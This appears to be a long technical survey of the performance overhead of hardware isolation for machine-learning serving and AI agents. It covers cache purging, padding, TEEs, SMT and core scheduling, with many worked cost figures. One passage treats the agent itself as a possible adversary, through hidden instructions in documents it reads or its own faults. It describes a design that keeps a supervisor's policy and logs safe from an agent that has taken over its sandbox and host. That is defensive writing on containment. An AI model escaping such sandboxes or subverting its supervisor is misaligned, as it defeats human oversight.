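# The performance cost of hardware isolation for machine-learning workloads and AI agents

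## What hardware isolation is and how its cost is counted

Hardware isolation uses a computer's physical components, as well as software rules, to keep its programs separate from each other. Cloud providers depend on it when they rent parts of one server to customers who have no reason to trust each other. The same techniques now protect machine-learning training, serving (running a trained model to answer requests) and AI agents, in which a language model chooses a step, a software tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Isolation makes programs run more slowly, start later, or occupy hardware that others could have used. Published figures for this overhead are hard to compare because researchers measure it in different ways.

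### Two agents on one server

Two agents that work for different companies might share a server. One is fixing a bug and runs a test suite after every edit, while the other searches confidential documents. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, describe the common arrangement, in which the large model that steers each agent runs on a remote service and the tools run locally in containers, packages that give a program its own view of files and running processes. When the researchers raised the rate of requests on a virtual machine with 24 virtual processors, the tools began to compete for processor time, memory and disk. The two agents might also share a GPU, which runs a small model that ranks search results.

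A core is the part of a processor that runs a program's instructions. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists up to 256 cores, 512 threads (streams of instructions) and 16 memory channels (pathways to main memory) for the company's newest server processor. Main memory is slow compared with a core, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories near the cores. Each core has private caches and shares a larger one, the L3 cache, with neighbouring cores. A GPU is a separate processor, usually with its own memory. Its thousands of simple arithmetic units suit the matrix multiplications in neural networks. The main processor sends the GPU data and the functions to run on it, which are called GPU kernels.

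The kernel, the core of an operating system, divides processor time and memory among programs. A hypervisor works one level below and divides them among virtual machines, each of which has its own kernel.

How much hardware the two agents share depends on the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's 256-core processor has 128 MB of L3 cache for each group of 32 cores, so agents in different groups would have separate L3 caches but could still compete for memory channels. On Vera, a processor NVIDIA markets for agents, all 88 cores share one 164 MB L3 cache.

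Ordinary memory protection stops either agent from reading the other's data. The operating-system kernel gives each program a page table, which maps the program's addresses to physical memory, and the processor blocks any access outside that map. But page tables don't control how long accesses take. If the first agent's test suite fills the shared cache, it pushes out the second agent's data, and the second agent's next accesses take longer. The delay depends on what the first agent was doing, so it can reveal information about that activity. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) traces such leaks to competition for hardware with limited capacity or bandwidth. A leak is called a side channel if the sender reveals the information unintentionally and a covert channel if it does so deliberately. Both break the separation between security domains. A security domain is any program,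 virtual machine, agent or customer that must not read or influence others except through permitted channels.

### Dividing hardware in space and in time

Ge and colleagues explain that an operating system can remove this interference by emptying a shared part between uses or by dividing it. Emptying works only where domains take turns. Domains on different cores use the L3 cache at the same time, so the operating system must divide it.

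Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 31 designs for trusted execution environments, give the fuller taxonomy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a compartment, enforced by the processor, that the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter. The survey sorts isolation first by how a design partitions a resource:

- In spatial isolation, each domain gets its own cores, cache, memory or slice of a GPU, and the parts are in use at the same time. This suits hardware that is cheap to duplicate or split. NVIDIA advertises a rack of up to 256 Vera processors for more than 22,500 agent environments, often with dedicated cores; 256 times 88 is 22,528, which works out at one environment per core.
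- In temporal isolation, domains use the same hardware in turn, and a purge at each switch empties caches, address-translation buffers and whatever else still holds traces of the last domain. How much a given system really purges varies a great deal.
- Mixed designs divide a resource but move the dividing lines over time. A region of memory belongs to one domain now and to another later.

The choice depends on the component. Schneider and colleagues report that in every design they studied, compartments take turns using a core's registers, because reserving a core for one compartment wastes capacity and limits how many compartments fit on the chip. For main memory, most designs use the mixed form.

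The survey also distinguishes logical from cryptographic enforcement. With logical enforcement, the hardware checks each access against a record of who owns what and refuses unauthorized ones. With cryptographic enforcement, an outsider may reach the stored bytes but cannot decrypt them without the key, and an authentication code reveals tampering. Only encryption protects against someone with a probe on the wires between processor and memory. But it takes time and storage, and Schneider and colleagues judge it unsuitable for caches and the inside of a core. Designs therefore tend to use access checks inside the chip and encryption where data leave it, for instance on the way to a GPU.

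### Whom each boundary keeps out

Three adversaries matter for our two agents: the other tenant, the host (whoever controls the server's operating system and hypervisor), and the agent itself, which may become harmful because of instructions hidden in a document it reads or a fault of its own. *SideKernel* (2026), a proposal for sandboxing coding agents, treats agents as untrusted components and classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies: above a shared operating-system kernel, inside a programming language's runtime, or around a separate kernel. Adding TEEs and separate machines to this list gives a rough order of strength.

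| Boundary | What neighbours still share | Another tenant | The host | The agent inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Operating-system kernel, often files and network, all hardware | Memory protection only | No protection | Weak: the agent keeps its user's permissions |
| Container | Operating-system kernel, all hardware | Separate files and processes, unless the operating-system kernel has a flaw | No protection | Same limit as for tenants |
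| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | Strong, apart from timing | No protection | Strong, unless the hypervisor has a flaw |
| TEE | Hardware | Strong, apart from timing | Protects secrecy and integrity | Strong, and can shield a supervisor in a second TEE |
| Separate machine | Network | Strong, timing inside the machine included | Depends on who runs the machine | Strong up to the network connection |

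The main reason to move from a virtual machine to a TEE is to protect the workload from the host. *Airlock* (2026) uses this protection to guard against a misbehaving agent. Its design puts the agent in one confidential VM (a virtual machine that runs as a TEE) and the supervisor, the software that enforces policy and keeps the logs, in another. The aim is for policy and logs to survive even if the agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host's operating system.

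The protection in that row usually doesn't cover timing channels. Schneider and colleagues note that vendors of most commercial TEEs exclude side channels from the attacks they claim to stop, and recommend general countermeasures instead. The measured overhead of a confidential VM therefore usually leaves out the additional overhead of closing timing channels. Nothing in the table limits what an agent does through a channel it has permission to use.

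### A cost model

Most of the costs of isolation fit one formula:

relative run time = 1 + s + n × c

Here the unprotected program has a run time of 1. The term s is the slowdown from having a smaller share of the hardware, such as half the cache. The number of boundary crossings per second of unprotected run time is n, and c is the extra time in seconds that isolation adds to each crossing. A boundary crossing is any transfer of control or data between security domains, such as a context switch (a core's change from one program to another), a system call (a program's request to the operating-system kernel), a copy to the GPU, or a message between virtual machines. Spatial isolation mainly increases s, while temporal isolation mainly increases n × c.

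The value of c has a direct and an indirect part, a distinction Ge and colleagues apply to purges. The direct part is the time the purge takes. The indirect part is the time the program then loses fetching its data again from slower memory because the caches are empty.

Suppose, for illustration, that each crossing takes an extra 5 microseconds and s is zero. A program that crosses 100 times a second has n × c = 100 × 0.000005 = 0.0005, so its run time grows by 0.05%. A program that crosses 100,000 times a second has n × c = 0.5, so its run time grows by 50%. If both programs also lose some cache, with s = 0.1, their relative run times become 1.1005 and 1.6. Almost all of the first program's slowdown now comes from its smaller share of hardware, so faster crossings would barely help. The second program would gain far more from bundling its crossings. Reducing them to 1,000 a second, with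 c unchanged, would cut n × c from 0.5 to 0.005.

Crossings are counted per second of unprotected run time because isolation slows the program and so lowers the measured rate. With isolation on and s at zero, each original second of the busy program takes 1.5 seconds, so a monitoring tool would count only about 66,700 crossings a second. Multiplying that rate by 5 microseconds gives an overhead of 33% instead of the correct 50%.

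An early test of the formula on real machines comes from the 2018 Linux patches that removed most of the operating-system kernel's memory from programs' page tables, which added work to every system call. Brendan Gregg, then an engineer at Netflix, estimated the overhead at about 2% for 50,000 system calls a second per processor, according to The Register's *Meltdown's Linux patches alone add big load to CPUs* (2018). That implies a c of 0.4 microseconds. In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, Gregg (2018) expected an overhead of less than 0.5% for services below 10,000 calls a second, which is consistent with the formula. For a database with 75,000 calls a second and a large amount of frequently used data, he predicted a loss of about 4% from his curves and measured 5%.

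The prediction failed on a stress test with 210,000 system calls and 27,000 context switches a second, which should have lost less than 12% and lost 25%. Gregg traced the loss to address translation, because the processor was spending its time looking up page tables again after each flush. He guessed that this application was more sensitive to flushing than his test program. So c depends on both the mechanism and the program, and a value taken from one program may be off by a factor of two for another. Across all his tests, the overhead ranged from 1% to over 800%. The patches are now old, but c depends on the program for other mechanisms too.

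A newer study from the vendor Confidential.ai, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), found that each submission of a GPU kernel takes about 12 microseconds longer when the GPU runs in its encrypted mode. Their synthetic test made 181 submissions per step, and a step took 2,644 microseconds without protection. By the formula, encrypted mode should add 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds, for a relative run time of 1.82, but they measured 2.41. When they recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, the relative run time fell to 1.04, so the number of crossings clearly drives the cost. Asad and Grunseid present the experiment as establishing the full mechanism, but it leaves about 1,500 microseconds per step unexplained. Slower copies back from the GPU, which they describe elsewhere in the study, may account for some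 of that time.

The formula is useful for finding which term dominates and estimating its size, but it does not replace measuring the real workload.

### Time, throughput and the costs outside the formula

Overhead can mean either extra run time or lost throughput (work finished per second). A program that takes 50% longer does 1/1.5 = 0.667 of the work in the same time, a throughput loss of 33%. If run time is multiplied by r, the throughput loss is 1 − 1/r. The two measures are nearly equal for small overheads, since 2% more time is a 1.96% loss, but confusing them is badly misleading for large ones. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a job that goes from 5 to 20 seconds, a 300% slowdown that some papers would report as 75%. Gregg's 800% can only be extra time, because no program can lose more than 100% of its throughput.

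Lost throughput can also understate the overhead of isolation. If a processor is busy 10% of the time, it can do the extra work in its idle time and finish as many requests as before. Throughput falls only once the server reaches capacity. Van der Kouwe and colleagues checked 50 papers on security defences, from 2010 and 2015, and found that 16 of the 43 to which the point applied had treated a drop in throughput as the overhead. The same mistake is possible with agents, because a tool container that waits for a remote model is idle much of the time. A test with one agent on an otherwise empty server can therefore make almost any isolation seem to have no overhead.

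Added latency is the extra wait for a single request. It can rise without reducing throughput if the server has other requests to work on during the wait. A person in conversation with a model notices the delay, but it makes little difference to an overnight batch job.

Start-up time is not part of n × c, because a compartment starts only once. Its relative effect depends on how long the compartment runs. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter kind of sandbox, argues that the set-up of containers and microVMs (virtual machines stripped down to start fast) can be out of proportion to a 50-millisecond Python call. It aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, which would still add up to 20% to such a call but almost nothing to an hour-long session.

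Evaluations often leave out memory use. In the survey by van der Kouwe and colleagues, 23 of the 50 papers measured only run time. For agents that would be a serious omission, since *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of 144 coding tasks, identifies memory, not processor time, as the main limit on how many agents fit on a server. The agent software uses a steady 185 MB or so, and tool calls add bursts that reach up to 15.4 times the average. Any isolation that gives each agent its own operating-system kernel adds to the steady use.

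Those bursts also lead to stranded capacity, which is hardware reserved for one domain that sits idle when others could use it. Choi and colleagues note that a fixed reservation is wasted while an agent waits for its model, and that a smaller one delays the tools when they run. An operator who reserved memory for a peak of 15.4 times the average would use about 6% of it on average. Run time doesn't measure this loss, because the protected program may run as fast as ever while other programs no longer fit on the machine.

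### The choice of baseline

The measured overhead of a protected system depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 2 on Intel processors in four settings, including a bare machine, a plain virtual machine (VM) and a confidential VM using Intel's TDX technology. The confidential VM's overhead was 5.51–10.68% relative to the bare machine, across both throughput and time per generated token, and 3.02–7.01% relative to the plain VM. The plain VM's overhead relative to the bare machine was 1.82–5.38%.

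The 3–7% figure applies to a company that already rents virtual machines, because it has the overhead of virtualization either way, while the larger range applies to a company that currently runs its models on bare machines. Van der Kouwe and colleagues argue that the baseline should normally be the original system with no defences, and that a baseline that already includes virtualization leaves out part of the overhead. They found an unsuitable baseline in 12 of the 50 papers they reviewed.

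*EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI on processors and GPUs, shows how much a reported overhead can depend on the baseline. It reports no performance overhead for model serving compared with a confidential VM whose GPU is already in encrypted mode. This result excludes the overhead of the confidential VM and the GPU's encrypted mode, which the paper measures separately against an unprotected machine.

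The choice of baseline also affects averages. Suppose isolation increases one program's running time from 1 second to 2 and reduces another's from 2 seconds to 1. The ratios of isolated to unprotected running time are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so isolation appears to make programs 25% slower. If the isolated system is the baseline instead, the mean is still 1.25, but the unprotected system now appears 25% slower. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1 with either baseline, which is why van der Kouwe and colleagues accept no other average for ratios.

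Cost figures for agents also need a clear definition of which time the baseline includes. Choi and colleagues found that local tools took 39% of the total time in coding tasks but only 10.5% in web searches, which spent most of the remaining time waiting for remote services. Isolation that made local tools take 50% longer would lengthen a coding task by about 20% and a web search by about 5%. *AgentCgroup* reports a higher local share for coding tasks, 55–60%, because it includes the time to start containers and agents. If all of that local work took 50% longer, the task would take nearly 30% longer.

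## Clearing processor state between programs that take turns

When the two agents in the example share a core, the operating-system kernel runs one agent's tools for a few milliseconds, interrupts them with a timer, and starts the other's. Each agent's tools leave traces in the core's private caches, in the translation buffers, which hold recent page-table lookups, and in the branch predictor, which records which way a program went at recent forks in its code. The core uses that record to guess the next fork and start work early. A purge has to clear all three. The same purge can add less than 1% to a program's run time or more than 17%, depending mainly on how often it happens.

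### One protected switch, step by step

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code does what its specification says. In 2018 Ge and colleagues added what they call time protection to an experimental version of it. If the first agent's turn has just run out, the switch goes like this:

1. A timer interrupts the first agent's tools. seL4 blocks the device signals that belong to this agent, so that none can disturb the next turn.
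2. seL4 changes over to the second agent's page tables.
3. The core writes changed data back to the next level of memory. Many first-level caches hold a program's latest changes for a while before passing them on, and emptying such a cache too early would destroy them.
4. The core empties its first-level caches, translation buffers and branch predictor.
5. seL4 reads in the small amount of data that all domains share, always in the same way, so that the speed of later accesses does not depend on the first agent.
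6. seL4 waits until a preset time has passed since the timer went off.
7. seL4 restarts the timer and lets the second agent run.

The wait in step 6 is padding. Writing data back takes longer if the outgoing program changed more of it, so the length of the switch can reveal how much the program changed. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, found that a purge without padding made this leak worse than no purge at all. The leak came close to 8 bits per switch, the most their test could carry. Padding closes the leak, but every switch must then last as long as the slowest possible one. Ge and colleagues padded each switch to 58.8 microseconds on an Intel desktop processor and 62.5 microseconds on a slower Arm chip.

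Domains also share the operating-system kernel, and a program's system calls affect which parts of the kernel's code and data are in the larger caches. Ge and colleagues measured a leak of 395 bits per second by this route, even with the programs' own memory fully separated. They cloned seL4 to give each domain a private copy of the kernel's code, its stack and nearly all its data, which reduced the leak to a negligible level. Running on a clone added almost nothing to the run time of their benchmark programs. Support for cloning made messages between programs 13–15% slower on the Arm chip, because it rules out a shortcut in address translation, but the change on Intel was within about 1%. Cloning also takes memory. The original copy, which remains in memory unused, occupies about 216 KiB on a single Intel core. That is tiny for seL4, but a much larger kernel would be harder to copy and divide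 in this way.

### The purge and the slow start after it

Ge and colleagues found that, in the worst case, purging the first-level caches on Intel took 25.5 microseconds and the slow start afterwards added 1.1 microseconds. The corresponding times on Arm were 20 microseconds for the purge and 24.5 for the slow start.

The Intel purge took so long because the processor had no instruction for emptying only the first-level caches. seL4 had to read through a block of memory as large as the data cache, then jump through another as large as the instruction cache. The reads took less than 0.5 microseconds. The jumps took nearly all the remaining time because the processor mispredicted each one. Ge and colleagues expected dedicated instructions for emptying these caches to bring the total well below 1 microsecond.

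An ordinary seL4 switch takes far less time. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, reports 400–600 cycles (ticks of the processor's clock). On the Intel machine, an unprotected switch took 0.18 to 0.5 microseconds and a protected one took 30 microseconds. Emptying every cache, including the large shared one, raised that to 271 microseconds, not counting the slow start. Time protection therefore clears only the state private to the core and divides the larger caches among domains.

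Ge and colleagues consider the indirect cost mostly unimportant in practice. If another program has just run for a full turn, it has already displaced most of the first program's data from the small caches, so the purge removes little that the first program could still use.

A purge in the middle of a program's work can slow the program by much more than the time spent waiting for the purge. In *MI6*, Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues (2018) designed a processor for TEEs and tested it on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like another chip. The processor purged its state at every interrupt, error or system call, and again when it returned to the program. On standard benchmarks under Linux, the programs spent an average of only 0.4% of their run time waiting for these purges, but they took 5.4% longer in total, and the worst-affected one took 10.9% longer.

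The branch predictor caused the slowdown. Its mispredictions rose from 18.3 to 24.3 per thousand instructions, while cache and translation misses hardly changed. Each purge stalled the core for 512 cycles, so these averages imply roughly 6,400 cycles of slower running afterwards. The same program often resumed after a short system call, and without the purge the branch predictor would still have been trained on it. Bourgeat and colleagues suggest saving each program's predictor state and restoring it later, if that proves practical.

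MI6 increased the run time of protected programs by 16.4% on average. Purging accounts for about a third of that, and the rest comes mainly from changes to the shared cache. MI6 divides the cache and the registers that track its outstanding misses among domains, and it serves the cache's request queue in strict rotation. These changes slow every program on the chip, while purging slows only the protected ones. The 16.4% excludes memory encryption. It also excludes the slow, cautious mode in which MI6 copies data into and out of a protected program, because Bourgeat and colleagues expected such copies to be rare. An agent that constantly exchanges data with tools outside its compartment would not fit that assumption.

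### Purging with a single instruction

Wistoff and colleagues added the missing hardware support to a small core based on RISC-V, an openly published instruction set that anyone may extend. Their instruction, fence.t, saves the program's place, writes changed data back, waits for pending transfers and clears the caches. It then resets all other storage cells in the core except those holding data the program needs, and the core resumes from the saved place.

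In the worst case, when the data cache was full of modified data, the sequence took 21,755 cycles from the timer interrupt. Reaching the instruction took 3,077 cycles, and writing back and emptying the data cache took 18,646, or 86% of the total. Waiting for pending transfers and resetting everything else took 16 cycles each. Wistoff and colleagues rounded the total up to 22,000 cycles for padding.

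When Wistoff and colleagues cleared only the components already known to leak, some leaks remained, such as one through the circuit that chooses which cache entry to replace. Resetting everything closed the leaks they tested. It took 22,450 cycles, compared with 22,402 for the partial clearing, and its hardware added about 0.4% to the core's area. A purge that used only existing instructions took 41,152 cycles and still left much of the data-cache leak open.

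At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second, fence.t adds about 2.1% to run time. Wistoff and colleagues calculated this figure from the length of the switch, not by timing whole applications. It falls to 0.3% with a data cache that passes on every change immediately, because there is then nothing to write back.

In *SIMF*, Li, Hopkins and Parameswaran (2020) tried the same idea on another RISC-V core. Their single instruction emptied the core's private state in about 16,000 cycles, compared with about 91,000 for the existing cache-emptying routine on an Arm core. In seL4, the average time for a scheduling decision that changed threads rose from 941 to 8,568 cycles. The time varied considerably between switches, so a padded version would have taken longer than this average.

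Both cores had 32 KiB data caches, and the two purges took similar times per KiB, about 500 cycles for SIMF and 580 for fence.t's write-back. MI6's purge, also for 32 KiB caches, took only 16 cycles per KiB. Li and colleagues object that MI6's purge does not write changed data back and so would not work with the caches in most real processors. The MI6 paper assumes a shared cache that can accept one evicted entry per cycle. If MI6's purges took as long as SIMF's worst case, the wait alone would grow from 0.4% to about 12.5% of run time, so MI6's low direct overhead is a weak guide to the overhead on other processors.

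### The length of a turn

Li and colleagues tested the same purge at two frequencies on a set of small embedded programs. Purging once per program made the average run 0.76% longer, while a system call without a purge made it 0.58% longer. Purging at every entry to the operating-system kernel made the average run 17.5% longer. A text-search program took about 70% longer and a sorting program about 50% longer, because both make many system calls.

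If a program runs for a full turn between purges, n × c in the cost model is the time lost to one purge divided by the length of the turn. The table applies this to the Intel measurements by Ge and colleagues, combining direct and indirect losses where they measured both.

| Length of turn | First-level purge (26.6 µs) | Padded switch (58.8 µs) | Purge of all caches (520 µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2.7% extra time | 5.9% | 52% |
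| 10 ms | 0.27% | 0.59% | 5.2% |
| 100 ms | 0.027% | 0.059% | 0.52% |

Ge and colleagues also timed whole programs with 10-millisecond turns, which offers a partial check on slowdowns predicted from switch times. Padding lengthened each switch by roughly 30 microseconds on both machines, which should add about 0.3 percentage points to the slowdown. It added 0.2–0.4 points on Arm and 0.6–0.7 on Intel, where the increase was about twice the prediction but still small.

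Their complete system, with purges, padding and divided caches, changed run times by between −5.8% and 5.5%. In both the baseline and the protected runs, the measured program shared its core with another that constantly disturbed the caches. Some run times fell because dividing the caches shielded the program from much of this disturbance. With a less disruptive program on the same core, the protection would have had a smaller benefit to offset its overhead.

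For our two agents, the number of purges depends on how often the core switches between their companies. A test suite may make thousands of system calls in one turn, but none of them requires a purge if the agent's domain includes the copy of the operating-system kernel that handles them. Programs that trust each other can also share a domain and switch among themselves with only the ordinary overhead.

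Longer turns reduce the share of time spent switching, but they delay communication between domains. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) bases its proofs on a version of seL4 that gives each domain a fixed turn in strict rotation. A message to another domain on the same core waits until the current turn ends. Suppose an agent and its tool server are in separate domains that alternate on one core every 100 milliseconds. A request waits up to 100 milliseconds for the tool's turn, which lasts another 100 before the agent can read the reply. Each call therefore takes 100–200 milliseconds, even if the tool needs only one. With 1-millisecond turns, the delay falls to 1–2 milliseconds, but the padded switches take 5.9% extra time. If the agent has nothing else to do while it waits, the core sits idle for the rest of the agent's turn.

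### Minimum run times

A method with less overhead is to limit how often one virtual machine can interrupt another. In 2014 Varadarajan, Ristenpart and Swift, in *Scheduler-based Defenses against Cross-VM Side-channels*, studied a setting in the Xen hypervisor that guarantees each virtual machine a minimum run time. Xen normally lets a virtual machine run for up to 30 milliseconds, but another that has just received a network packet can interrupt it sooner. The most advanced attack of the time used this to interrupt its victim every 16 microseconds on average. A guarantee of even 0.1 milliseconds stopped the attack.

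The guarantee can make other programs wait longer. When Varadarajan and colleagues forced a network service to share one core with a busy computation, the slowest 5% of requests waited about as long as the minimum run time, or about 5 milliseconds for a 5-millisecond guarantee. With eight virtual processors free to move among four cores, the same guarantee raised this latency by only 4% on average, because Xen moved the network services to idle cores and left the computations together on others. A fully loaded server has no idle cores, so the 4% figure applies to a machine with some spare capacity.

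A minimum run time does not protect a program that gives up the core early. Varadarajan and colleagues therefore added a routine that overwrites the first-level caches and the branch predictor. It runs only when a virtual machine stops before its minimum is up and the core may go to a different one. The routine itself takes 8.4 microseconds. In a worst-case test with constant switching, it added 10–50 microseconds to median latency, compared with using the minimum run time alone. About a third of this came from running the routine, and most of the rest came from reloading data afterwards. For a very short exchange such as a network ping, the increase was 17%. Alongside an ordinary web server, the routine added 20–30 microseconds, or 10–20 if the hypervisor ran it immediately, using idle time.

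This is a weaker guarantee than time protection. Varadarajan and colleagues call it soft isolation. They accept occasional failures and do not claim to stop attacks not yet devised. They also tested it on an older six-core Intel server. Still, purging only after early exits is a sensible way to lower n, and the method needs no new hardware.

### Newer results on Linux and server processors

Recent work often clears or protects one component at a time. *PhantomFetch* (2025) clears the prefetcher, the part of a core that tries to fetch data before a program needs it. At each Linux context switch, a few extra memory reads overwrite the prefetcher's stored state. In 97.6% of the measurements, these reads took less than 0.6% of the time spent on the switch. The program then runs up to 0.2% slower with an untrained prefetcher, a figure *PhantomFetch* takes from earlier work. The combined estimate,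 a slowdown of up to 0.6%, is high because it applies to a program that does nothing but switch. A program that spends 1% of its time on switches would slow down by about 0.2%. The caches and the branch predictor must still be cleared separately.

Some designers try to avoid emptying branch predictors at all. *CIBPU* (2025) proposes a predictor with built-in protection and compares it in simulation with a rival design, HyBP. When programs switched very frequently, HyBP made certain programs nearly 19% slower, while the slowdown from CIBPU barely changed with the switching rate. If real chips behave the same way, CIBPU would suit agents whose tools start and stop constantly.

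Not every Linux protection acts at switches. *Top-Down Microarchitecture Analysis Without Causal Modelling Is Dangerous!* (2026) reports that on an older Intel server processor, the Xeon Gold 5120T, programs from a current benchmark suite ran 42% faster on average after a forced program termination than on a freshly started core. The core's internal measurements matched those of a machine started with one of Linux's branch-predictor protections turned off. The preprint infers that the protection had been limiting the supply of decoded instructions. In the cost model, such a slowdown belongs in s, and fewer switches would not reduce it. But 42% is a surprisingly large average for such a widely used protection, and the speedups for individual programs ranged from 0.2% to 185%. The effect should be reproduced on newer processors before performance estimates include it.

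### Hardware in use by several domains at once

Purging works only between turns, but many server cores run two threads at the same time, and both use the core's private caches and predictor. *CIBPU* omits purging from its two-thread tests because it offers no protection when the threads run together. Buckley and colleagues conclude that an operator must either turn the second thread off or give all of a core's threads to one domain. On AMD's 256-core, 512-thread processor, the operator would either lose the second threads' extra throughput or have to rent out only whole cores.

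Our two agents can also interfere with each other when they run on different cores. They share the L3 cache, which the operating system has to divide, and they compete for the connections between cores and for the memory channels. The designs by Ge and colleagues and by Buckley and colleagues don't cover those connections and channels. For their strictest case, Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by letting only one domain run on the whole processor at a time. On a 256-core processor, an agent whose tool uses a single thread would then leave 255 cores idle during its turn.

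Software cannot clear all of the state in today's processors, even on a single core. On the Intel machine, time protection left a small leak through the second-level cache. The leak shrank by almost 90% when Ge and colleagues turned the prefetcher off. According to Buckley and colleagues, mainstream Intel and Arm processors have predictor and prefetcher state that no documented instruction resets. Their proof framework assumes hardware with a complete reset, such as the one fence.t provides, and covers only one core with one thread.

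## Giving each program its own cores, cache and memory

Agents that run at the same time need separate parts of the hardware. How much this adds to s, the slowdown from a smaller share, depends on which part the operator divides and how much of it each agent needs.

### Hardware threads

Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel calls hyperthreading, lets one core run two threads at once. When one thread waits for memory, the other can use the arithmetic units. According to AMD's marketing brief *No Compromise* (2025), each thread on a Zen 5 core gets its own instruction decoder and a fixed half of some queues, but the two threads compete for most other parts of the core.

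The simplest way to stop that competition is to turn SMT off. AMD says SMT often improves performance by 30–50%, so turning it off would reduce throughput by 23–33%. Larabel (2025) tested a wider range of programs on a 64-core AMD server processor in *SMT Remains Very Advantageous For 5th Gen AMD EPYC Performance*. The table uses his results file, *AMD EPYC Zen 5 SMT Comparison*.

| Workload | SMT on | SMT off | Throughput lost |
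|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, 8-billion-parameter model | 50.4 tokens/s | 50.5 tokens/s | None |
| Vehicle detection in images | 7,671 frames/s | 7,259 frames/s | 5.4% |
| English–German translation | 791 requests/s | 706 requests/s | 10.7% |
| Compiling Linux | 190.7 s | 220.7 s | 13.6% |
| Nginx web server, 500 connections | 574,247 requests/s | 495,325 requests/s | 13.7% |
| PostgreSQL database, read-only | 4.84 million transactions/s | 3.63 million transactions/s | 25.1% |
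| General processor stress test | 207,237 operations/s | 146,670 operations/s | 29.2% |

Latency can improve even as throughput falls. The average translation request took 40.4 milliseconds with SMT on and 22.6 with it off. Multiplying throughput by latency gives about 32 requests in progress at a time with SMT on and 16 with it off. Each request finished sooner with SMT off because fewer requests shared the cores.

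A program's other protections also affect how much performance it loses when SMT is turned off. *Visor* (2020), a system for private video analysis in the cloud, hides which data it accesses by using algorithms that keep the processor's vector units busy, which leaves little idle hardware for a second thread. Turning SMT off therefore reduced its performance by only 5%, compared with 30% for the unprotected system.

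*A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning for Cache-Side-Channel Elimination* (2017) argues that cloud providers could not accept a loss of even 20% across a whole machine. They could instead rent out only whole cores, but this limits the number of customers. ServeTheHome notes that a processor with 192 cores and 384 threads can then hold at most 192 customers. An agent whose tools use only one thread leaves its core's other thread idle.

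Core scheduling is a more flexible version of the same idea. The operator groups tasks that can safely share a core, and the operating-system kernel never runs tasks from different groups on the same core at the same time. Linux has included the feature since version 5.14. The ChromeOS team, which led much of its development, uses it to separate only untrusted threads, such as those that display web pages, so trusted threads keep the full benefit of SMT.

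Faggioli (2019) points out that core scheduling may leave a hardware thread idle even when tasks are waiting. Suppose four agents share two cores, and each agent has one single-threaded tool ready to run. Only two of the tools can run at once, as if SMT were off. If two agents had two tools each, all four tools could run at once.

The loss can be large on a crowded server. In one early test, a MySQL database lost 60% of its performance under core scheduling. It was running beside 96 other virtual machines, each with one virtual processor, on a server with three virtual processors for every hardware thread (jdesfossez, 2020, *Completing and merging core scheduling*). Turning SMT off would have doubled that ratio. On a server with spare capacity, neither core scheduling nor turning SMT off caused a significant loss. Small agent sandboxes with one virtual processor each could recreate the crowded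 conditions.

Crowding can also make the sharing of processor time unfair. When Chen, Gruza and colleagues at Intel ran four software threads per hardware thread on a 2020 development version, processor-heavy programs got more than their share and databases got less.

Core scheduling does not replace purging, because different groups can still use a core in turn (Fernandes and Zijlstra, *Core Scheduling*, 2021). It also leaves a gap during system calls, when the operating-system kernel may run on one thread while an untrusted program runs on the other. According to a session description from the Linux Plumbers Conference, closing this gap would greatly reduce performance.

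### Whole cores, with the hypervisor elsewhere

Many cloud customers already have cores to themselves. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) reports that every current virtual machine on Amazon's main cloud service occupies at least one whole core, and that Microsoft does not promise the same processor time to more than one outside customer. The main exception is burstable machines, a cheaper type for programs that are idle most of the time.

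However, the hypervisor still runs on the customer's core. When a guest (the software inside a virtual machine) needs something only the hypervisor can do, the core switches from the guest to the hypervisor. This switch, called a VM exit, leaves traces of both in the same caches and predictors.

*Quarantine* (Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues, 2023) moves nearly all of the hypervisor to a separate core, leaving a small piece on the guest's core. At each exit, this piece leaves a message in shared memory, and the hypervisor's core does the work and replies. By the paper's count, 24 of the 27 known attacks of this type on Intel processors depend on hardware inside a single core, so the separation blocks them.

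They first tried to separate ordinary programs from the operating-system kernel in the same way, but this proved impractical. The simplest system call took 0.04 microseconds normally, 0.72 microseconds when the kernel ran on another core, and 5.09 microseconds when eight programs shared one kernel core. Thousands of places in Linux's code also depend on the kernel running on the same core as the program it serves. After two person-years of work, the prototype supported only a few dozen system calls. VM exits are rarer than system calls and already take longer, so the added delay of using another core matters less.

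For a fair comparison, Hertogh and colleagues gave the protected and unprotected systems the same number of hardware threads. Quarantine ran its hypervisor on one of these threads, which left one fewer for its guest. On LMbench, a set of small operating-system tests, operations took 11.2% longer on average (geometric mean) under Quarantine. Individual results ranged from 24% less time to 44% more.

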